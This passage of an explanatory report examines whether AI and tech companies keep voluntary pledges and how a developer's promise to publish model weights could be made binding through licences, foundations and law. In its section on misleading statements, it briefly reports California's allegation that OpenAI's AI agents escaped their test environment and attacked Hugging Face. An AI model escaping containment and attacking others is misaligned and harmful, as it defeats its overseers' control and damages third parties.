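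Even an exact return rate would not show how often companies keep a promise to stay open, because Foster's list contains only companies that changed their licences and omits those that kept them. A proper study would begin with every company that had promised to keep its software open, including those nobody has written about. It would also exclude companies, such as HashiCorp, that relicensed without having clearly promised anything.

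### The White House commitments

AI companies' safety promises are easier to study because many companies signed the same text. In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the White House, including testing their models, protecting unreleased weights, sharing information about risks and publicly reporting their models' capabilities and limits. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

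*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments' text. A company scored one point on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero if the researchers found no such document.

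The sixteen companies averaged 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, and Apple came last with four. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven scores of zero.

These percentages measure public evidence that companies kept their promises, not the share of promises kept. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report to the public. Under the others, a company could do everything it had promised, publish nothing about it and score zero. That is especially likely for the commitment to protect model weights, since describing security measures in detail can help thieves. The method works better for the public reporting commitment, because a company that publishes nothing has broken it.

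The companies also had different amounts of time to keep their pledges. Apple signed about five months before the cut-off date, while the first seven companies signed almost a year and a half before it. Earlier signatories tended to score higher, but they were also mostly the larger AI developers.

Wang and colleagues partly blamed the White House text, which was often vague and set up no way to monitor the companies. They recommended that companies report after six months on what they had done for each commitment, partly to show whether the promise had changed anything. A company gets the same point whether it published its test results because of the promise or would have published them anyway.

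### The Seoul commitments and xAI's late framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies made a promise that is much easier to check. Each agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure severe risks from its models and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. According to the law firm Freshfields, the companies were to release details of these thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Four more signed later.

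Three organisations have checked the results. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen signatories when the deadline passed in February 2025. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, listed the published frameworks in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine leading companies, seven of which had signed.

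| Count | Date | Test | Signatories that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | February 2025 | Publicly met every part of the commitment | 6 of 16 |
| METR | December 2025 | Published a framework | 12 of 20 |
| Future of Life Institute | June 2026 | Published a framework | 5 of 7 |

The rise in the pass rate from 38% to 60% and then 71% doesn't show that companies steadily caught up, because the Midas Project applied a stricter test than METR and the Future of Life Institute looked only at prominent developers. Two of the seven signatories the institute looked at, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), had still published nothing two years after the Seoul summit.

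The result also depends on what counts as a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the twenty signatories as having failed to honour the commitment. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, one of the eight, IBM, had summarised its existing rules for governing AI, and another, Samsung, had released a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Counting both as having honoured the commitment would raise the rate from 60% to 70%.

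xAI published an eight-page draft in February 2025 and gave itself three months to finish it. The draft applied only to future models that xAI was not yet developing. 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*, quoting TechCrunch, reported that the three months had passed without a final version. By December METR included xAI among the companies with a published framework, so the promise was kept late.

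The Seoul promise could be checked because it called for companies to publish a framework by a certain date, but publishing one may not restrain a company much. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 report found that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a decision about releasing the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found many commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them.

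### Changes in transparency since 2023

Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index has tracked what AI developers disclose. Foundation models are large models, such as those behind chatbots, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 indicators, covering subjects such as training data, computing power, safety tests and how people use the model. The latest known edition is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

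| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

In 2025 IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Companies that publish model weights scored higher on average than those that don't. But Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged only 30, so a company can publish its weights and still reveal little about how it made the model.

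The 17-point fall in the average score in 2025 exaggerates the change in companies' transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) revised its indicators and made several harder to satisfy. It also scored four companies for the first time, giving them 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, and the fall would have been roughly half as large.

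Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31. That drop is too large to attribute to tougher indicators without further evidence. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report about themselves when the researchers contacted them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

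The index measures disclosure whether or not a company promised it, so a low score is not evidence of a broken pledge. AI21 Labs' missing energy figures would be a broken pledge only if the company had promised to keep publishing them.

The Future of Life Institute's grades have a similar limitation. Its panel grades each company on information sharing, using ten indicators. Some concern commitments such as the one made in Seoul, but another is whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Of the eight companies in both the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the 2026 edition, six received a lower grade for information sharing in 2026. xAI fell from C to D, and Anthropic from A- to B+. Google DeepMind and Meta improved. A change of a third of a grade means little, because one of the seven reviewers in 2026 was new to the panel and each reviewer could weight the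 indicators as they liked.

The institute also campaigns on AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that several of the institute's reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open-source developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. The complaint may be fair for some grades, but it does not explain why Mistral had not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

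### Which pledges get counted

Famous cases are a poor sample because broken pledges are more newsworthy than kept ones. Reporters covered Redis's licence change at once, but few would write about a company that kept its licence the same for another year. A pledge can also lapse without the public noticing. A company that stops answering requests for a free patent licence has no reason to announce it, and the people it ignores may never learn that others were ignored too.

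Counts of pledges tend to leave out vague promises. Ehrnsperger and Tietze excluded a patent policy from the software company Novell and a "social contract" from the drug company Allergan because the wording was too vague. That was sensible for a study of licensing terms, but in a study of whether pledges last, it would probably make companies look more reliable than they are, since vague promises are the easiest to abandon without clearly breaking them.

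Companies can also rewrite a promise before it becomes hard to keep. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 report found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. A researcher who checked only whether each company had followed its current policy would miss these changes, so dated copies of the original text, like those in the Patent Pledge Database, are useful.

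Pledges that nobody has tested, like most of those in the Eco-Patent Commons, may distort the counts most. In a hypothetical example, a researcher follows 20 patent pledges, each from a different company, for ten years. Ten never cost the company anything. The other ten become expensive to keep, and four of those companies honour their pledges, three openly revoke them and three quietly stop honouring them.

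| How the researcher counts (invented figures) | Kept | Counted | Kept rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pledge is kept unless the company openly revoked it | 17 | 20 | 85% |
| The researcher also finds the quiet lapses | 14 | 20 | 70% |
| The researcher leaves out the ten untested pledges | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| The researcher uses only news reports, which cover the three revocations and one kept pledge | 1 | 4 | 25% |

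The 40% figure matters most to a company deciding whether to build a factory around a competitor's patents, because the company needs the pledge to hold even when the competitor would rather break it. The 70% figure is the share of pledges of all kinds that companies still honour.

Recent pledges raise the rate for the same reason. At the end of 2020, a researcher would have recorded the promises by Elastic, Redis and Moderna as kept. By April 2024, all three companies had broken or narrowed them. It would be fairer to compare pledges at the same age, for example by measuring the share that companies still honoured after five years and excluding newer pledges.

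Leaving out untested pledges creates another problem, because researchers have to decide which ones were tested. They will naturally conclude that a company that broke its pledge was under pressure, but they may not see the pressure on a company that kept its pledge. They would therefore need to define pressure before looking at the outcomes, for instance as a competitor using the patents in a product that takes sales from their owner. Even this rule could leave out some of the strongest pledges, since a company that knows it would lose in court may never seriously consider breaking its pledge.

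## Ways to bind an AI developer's release promise

Outsiders could not enforce Musk's promise to publish Grok 3 because they had no copy of the weights, no licence and no exact date. A developer that wants people to rely on such a promise can provide these things in advance, and funders and governments can sometimes require them. The arrangement most likely to hold gives an independent foundation a copy of the model and permission to publish it. Most of the other tools depend on a public official deciding to act.

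### Irrevocable licences and the doubt over copyright

A developer that has already published a model can bind itself through the model's licence. The Apache licence, for example, describes its copyright and patent permissions as perpetual and irrevocable. Users can rely on the licence in court themselves, but it gives them no claim to the developer's next model.

AI adds another difficulty, because copyright may not protect model weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that weights are largely uncopyrightable and that a court could see them as purely functional. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also considers protection unlikely, since copyright requires a human author, but notes that there is no settled precedent.

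Doubt about whether a model can be copyrighted mostly helps people who have downloaded a freely licensed one. A developer that revoked the licence and sued for copyright infringement would first have to prove that it owned a copyright. The doubt hurts developers that attach conditions, such as Meta's $20 million limit for hosting companies. Meta might still enforce the limit as a contract, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and a hosting company could get the file from someone else without agreeing. Some American courts also refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying material that copyright does not protect. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no model developer had sued to enforce its terms.

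The Kluwer Copyright Blog (2024) suggested that a different right, the EU's database right, could cover weights if the developer had invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting their contents. Only people and companies based in the EU qualify, so Mistral might have this right but an American developer would not.

The Linux Foundation's OpenMDW licence avoids having to decide which rights exist. Version 1.1, which Dolan (2026) submitted to the Open Source Initiative in August in *For Approval*, permits any use of a model under whatever copyright, patent, database and trade-secret rights apply. The permission ends for anyone who sues over the model for patent or copyright infringement, unless they were sued first. Users accept the terms by using the model, which could help them avoid the problem Pfizer and BioNTech had in showing acceptance. But OpenMDW does not describe its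 permission as irrevocable, so a developer that wants to rule out revocation would have to promise that separately.

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 75 had no explicit licence. People who use those models can rely only on the developer's decision to publish them. Alibaba mostly releases Qwen under the Apache licence but also has a usage policy that restricts what people may do. Chae and colleagues conclude that the Apache licence does not allow such restrictions. A developer would therefore struggle to restrict a model released under a permissive licence by posting a policy on its website.

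### A licence that opens on a fixed date

HashiCorp's licence turns each release into open-source software after four years. An AI developer could similarly publish weights now under a restrictive licence that becomes the Apache licence on a stated date. The change would happen automatically, and anyone with a copy could rely on it.

A four-year wait before release would be far too long for most AI models. If a model's sales halve every six months, less than half a percent of its lifetime sales remain after four years. Release after six or twelve months would be much more useful to users.

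The main weakness is that the developer has to publish the weights at the start. If copyright does not protect them, people who never agreed to the licence may be free to sell access during the waiting period. A developer that needs a year of exclusive sales is unlikely to take that risk. The tool better suits a developer that is already willing to publish and restricts only a few large companies. Meta, for example, could have set an end date for its $20 million limit.

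### A foundation with its own copy

The KDE Free Qt Foundation has a licence to Qt, but it could not publish a version that the company had kept private. A foundation for AI models would therefore need the weights as well as a licence. The doubt over copyright makes having the weights even more important, because outsiders cannot use a model they do not have, even if the law allows it.

The developer would deposit the weights with a foundation when it launched the model, and the foundation would have to publish them if the developer missed the release date. The foundation could do this without a court order. If its founding documents made publication a charitable purpose, an attorney general could also act against trustees who failed to publish.

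A developer could hand over a damaged file or a weaker model. To prevent this, the foundation should run the model, compare its test results with those of the product on sale, and record a digital fingerprint of the file. The file would be easy to store, since a model the size of Muse Spark Open fits on a single large drive, but harder to secure, because thieves would have a second place to attack. The foundation could encrypt the file and divide the key among three trustees, so that unlocking it would require any two of them.

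The foundation could also fail if the developer controls its board or stops paying its costs. The developer should therefore pay those costs in advance and appoint fewer than half of the trustees.

### Donors' conditions and attorneys general

A funder can sign a contract that makes its money conditional on release. Suppose a donor gives $50 million to train a model, and the developer agrees to publish the weights within a year or pass the money to another charity. The donor could sue to enforce that contract, which Musk could not do because he had none. But if the model was earning $300 million a year, the developer might choose to give up the $50 million and keep the weights private.

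A charity can also make publication one of its legal purposes, which the state attorney general can then enforce. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

Delaware and California used this power when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The original non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General contains these terms:

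- The Foundation appoints the company's directors, and the company needs its written approval to change its mission or sell its material assets as a whole.
- The directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues.
- A Foundation committee can halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's risk thresholds.
- The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a change in the company's mission.
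- The San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes, and neither side can end the memorandum alone.

None of these terms requires OpenAI to publish a model. The memorandum preserves the mission as worded in the Foundation's certificate in 2025, five years after OpenAI replaced "open source" with "distribute". It also promises the Foundation access to the company's research and models, but on terms that preserve the value of the intellectual property. The attorneys general can more easily question OpenAI's release of a dangerous model than its decision to keep a safe one closed.

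The memorandum gives the attorney general a notice period before a sale, which would help if a buyer wanted to drop the mission. The attorney general could hire experts at the Foundation's expense and go to court if the sale appeared to breach the directors' duties, but the memorandum grants no power to veto the sale.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition critical of the change, called the result much better than OpenAI's first proposal. It also pointed out that one commitment in OpenAI's Charter would legally bind the company only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation. The same reasoning would apply to a release promise. A year later, *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaigners' assessment, found that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. Those nine would have to enforce a promise against a company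 they help to run.

Oversight also depends on getting information. The memorandum requires OpenAI to meet regularly with the attorney general's office and provide timely information about its operations. In September 2026, the office subpoenaed OpenAI about incidents involving its models (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It later accused the company of obstructing the investigation.

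### Merger conditions

A competition authority could go further than the European Commission did in Oracle's case by making publishing the model weights a condition of approving a merger. It could then fine the company or go back to court if the company did not publish them. It should also require any later buyer to accept the same duty, as the N-Data order did.

Authorities can impose a release condition only when a company wants to complete a deal, and they normally have to connect the condition to a loss of competition. When SpaceX bought xAI, for example, an authority that wanted to require Grok 3's release would have had to explain how combining a rocket company with an AI developer harmed customers for AI models. The case would be easier to make if one large model developer bought another whose open models had kept prices down. Some developers may avoid review by hiring a rival's staff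 and licensing its technology instead of buying the company.

### Misleading statements and California's SB 53

State attorneys general, like the FTC, can act against companies that deceive the public. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, but that its AI agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws and seeks penalties and a court order.

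If the claim succeeds, it will show that a company can be liable for general assurances about its AI work. A broken release promise is harder to fit into these laws. A company that honestly planned to publish and then changed its mind has not necessarily deceived anyone. The state would have a better case if an internal message showed that executives never meant to publish, or if the company kept advertising the release after cancelling it. A warning about forward-looking statements, like Moderna's, would give the company another defence. Even a successful case might end in a fine, without requiring the company to release the weights.

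California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has a narrower rule. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models or how they manage them. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead the public about whether they follow it. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

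SB 53 does not require a developer to publish weights or keep a promise to do so, but it could apply if the developer gave a false safety reason for breaking that promise. For example, if a company told the public that its model could help people make biological weapons when its own tests had found no such danger, the attorney general could challenge the statement, provided the model was large enough. A company that admitted it was withholding the weights to protect its sales would not violate this rule.

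### The European exemption and its limit

The EU's AI Act rewards openness without mandating it. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on the models. Developers of open-source models are exempt from both duties, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A developer that moves its next model to a restrictive licence loses the exemption for that model.

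The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, as Constantin noted, and the Act presumes such risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. The exemption therefore gives companies little reason to publish their strongest models, which they are most tempted to keep closed. It is also unclear which licences qualify. According to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), there is no settled consensus on how open-source principles apply to weights.

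For smaller models, less paperwork may encourage a developer that already leans towards publishing. A developer that expected to lose $100 million in sales by publishing would hardly do so just to avoid writing a technical file. Governments could offer a larger incentive, such as subsidised computing time for developers that agree to deposit their weights with a foundation, and demand repayment if a developer broke the agreement.

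### When publication would be dangerous or illegal

A binding promise could force a developer to publish the weights of a model that it later finds dangerous, and it cannot recall published weights. In *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good." But a developer that makes a promise at launch does not know whether its model will fit that description a year later.

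Waiting a year reduces this danger. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. If that gap held, a leading model published after twelve months would be five to eight months behind the best open models already available, so it would give attackers little new. But the estimate covers only cyber capabilities, and the gap could widen, particularly if other developers stopped publishing their models.

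Governments may also forbid publication. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence to export Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality and disabled both models worldwide. Under a similar order, a developer that had promised to publish weights would have to break either the promise or the law.

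The legal limits on such orders are unclear. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, notes that it is uncertain whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution. If they do, the US government would find it harder to ban their publication. China has not settled its position either. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called for both openness and controllable AI in July. An order could still stop Alibaba from publishing a model it was ready to release.

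### A safety exception with an outside judge

A developer can answer the objection by putting a safety exception in the promise. But if the developer decides when the exception applies, it can use it to avoid publishing whenever publication becomes expensive. Meta judged Muse Spark Open against its own framework, and OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release even when the risk thresholds would allow it. Both arrangements may be good ways to prevent harm, but neither would reassure someone who suspected a commercial motive.

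An outside evaluator would make the exception harder to abuse. The promise should name the dangers in advance, and the evaluator should retrain the weights as a hostile user might, then test what they can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the evaluator finds a danger, the developer should postpone publication for a fixed period and have the model tested again, so that an old finding cannot keep it closed indefinitely.

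The evaluator has its own incentives. A private organisation may depend on the developer for money or access to other models, and a government institute may share its government's political aims. Either would face severe criticism if it cleared a model that someone later used in an attack, but few people would notice if it blocked a harmless one, so an evaluator is likely to delay releases too often. Requiring written reasons and letting a second evaluator hear appeals would reduce this bias but not eliminate it.

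The evaluator could measure danger against the harm people can already do with other open models, or against a fixed limit. The first approach avoids blocking a model that would add no harm, but one reckless release could then justify many others. A fixed limit avoids that problem but may keep a model closed after its abilities have become common.

The exception largely answers the objection that a promise could force a developer to release a model it knows to be dangerous. It cannot protect against dangers that the tests miss, which is a problem for every open release. Users also have to accept an uncertain release date.

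### A twelve-month pledge in plain words

Suppose a developer launches a model on 1 March 2027 and wants to promise its weights a year later. The essential terms might be these:

1. *Release.* The developer will publish the model's complete weights, and the code needed to run them, by 1 March 2028 under the Apache licence.
2. *Deposit.* By 1 April 2027 it will give an independent foundation a tested copy, the money to carry out its duties, and an irrevocable licence to publish the model under these terms.
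3. *Missed date.* If the developer has not published by 1 March 2028, the foundation must do so within 14 days.
4. *Safety.* An evaluator chosen by the foundation will report by 1 February 2028. Publication will wait six months if the evaluator finds that the weights would substantially help someone to cause mass deaths or disable essential services. Each further delay needs a new test. If new evidence appears before publication, the foundation may pause once for 30 days to have it examined.
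5. *Government restrictions.* If publication is illegal, it will wait until 30 days after the restriction ends. The developer must apply for any permit available.
6. *Sale.* The developer will transfer the model only to a buyer that signs these terms.
7. *Enforcement.* The developer intends to be legally bound, and this pledge is not a forward-looking statement. The foundation may sue, and so may anyone who registers and pays $10.
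8. *Changes.* The developer may not withdraw or amend the pledge, and commercial reasons do not excuse delay.

The $10 fee gives registered users a contract with something exchanged on both sides. The deposit matters more because it lets outsiders see after one month, instead of twelve, whether the developer is serious.

### Testing the pledge

Suppose a larger company buys the developer in September 2027 and wants to keep the model closed. If it buys the developer's shares, the developer is still bound by its promise. If it buys only the model, the sixth term should bind the buyer. Even if the seller ignored that term, the foundation would have its copy and its licence, and would have to publish by 15 March 2028. The new owner could ask a judge to block publication, so the foundation needs enough money for a lawsuit. If the developer went bankrupt, American law would normally let the foundation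 keep its rights under the licence, although creditors might dispute how that law applies to model weights.

If the evaluator reports on 1 February 2028 that a retrained copy gives substantial help with biological weapons, publication moves to 1 September. The foundation can publish the model then if the evaluator tests it again in August and clears it. If the danger remains, the delays could continue for years without anyone breaking the pledge. A start-up that had planned its product around the model would have no remedy, so it should have a second model in mind.

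In November 2027 the developer changes strategy and decides to sell access to all its models and publish none. The foundation publishes anyway, whereas the developer could have abandoned a promise made in a blog post by saying nothing, as xAI did when Grok 3 fell due. The developer might try to use the safety exception, but it does not choose the evaluator or decide the result. Its best chance of escaping the promise would have been to refuse the deposit in April, but registered users could then have sued, eleven months before the release date.

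The developer could still keep its next model closed, because the pledge covers only one. It could extend the pledge to every future model, but few investors would agree to let it give up control of products it had not yet designed.
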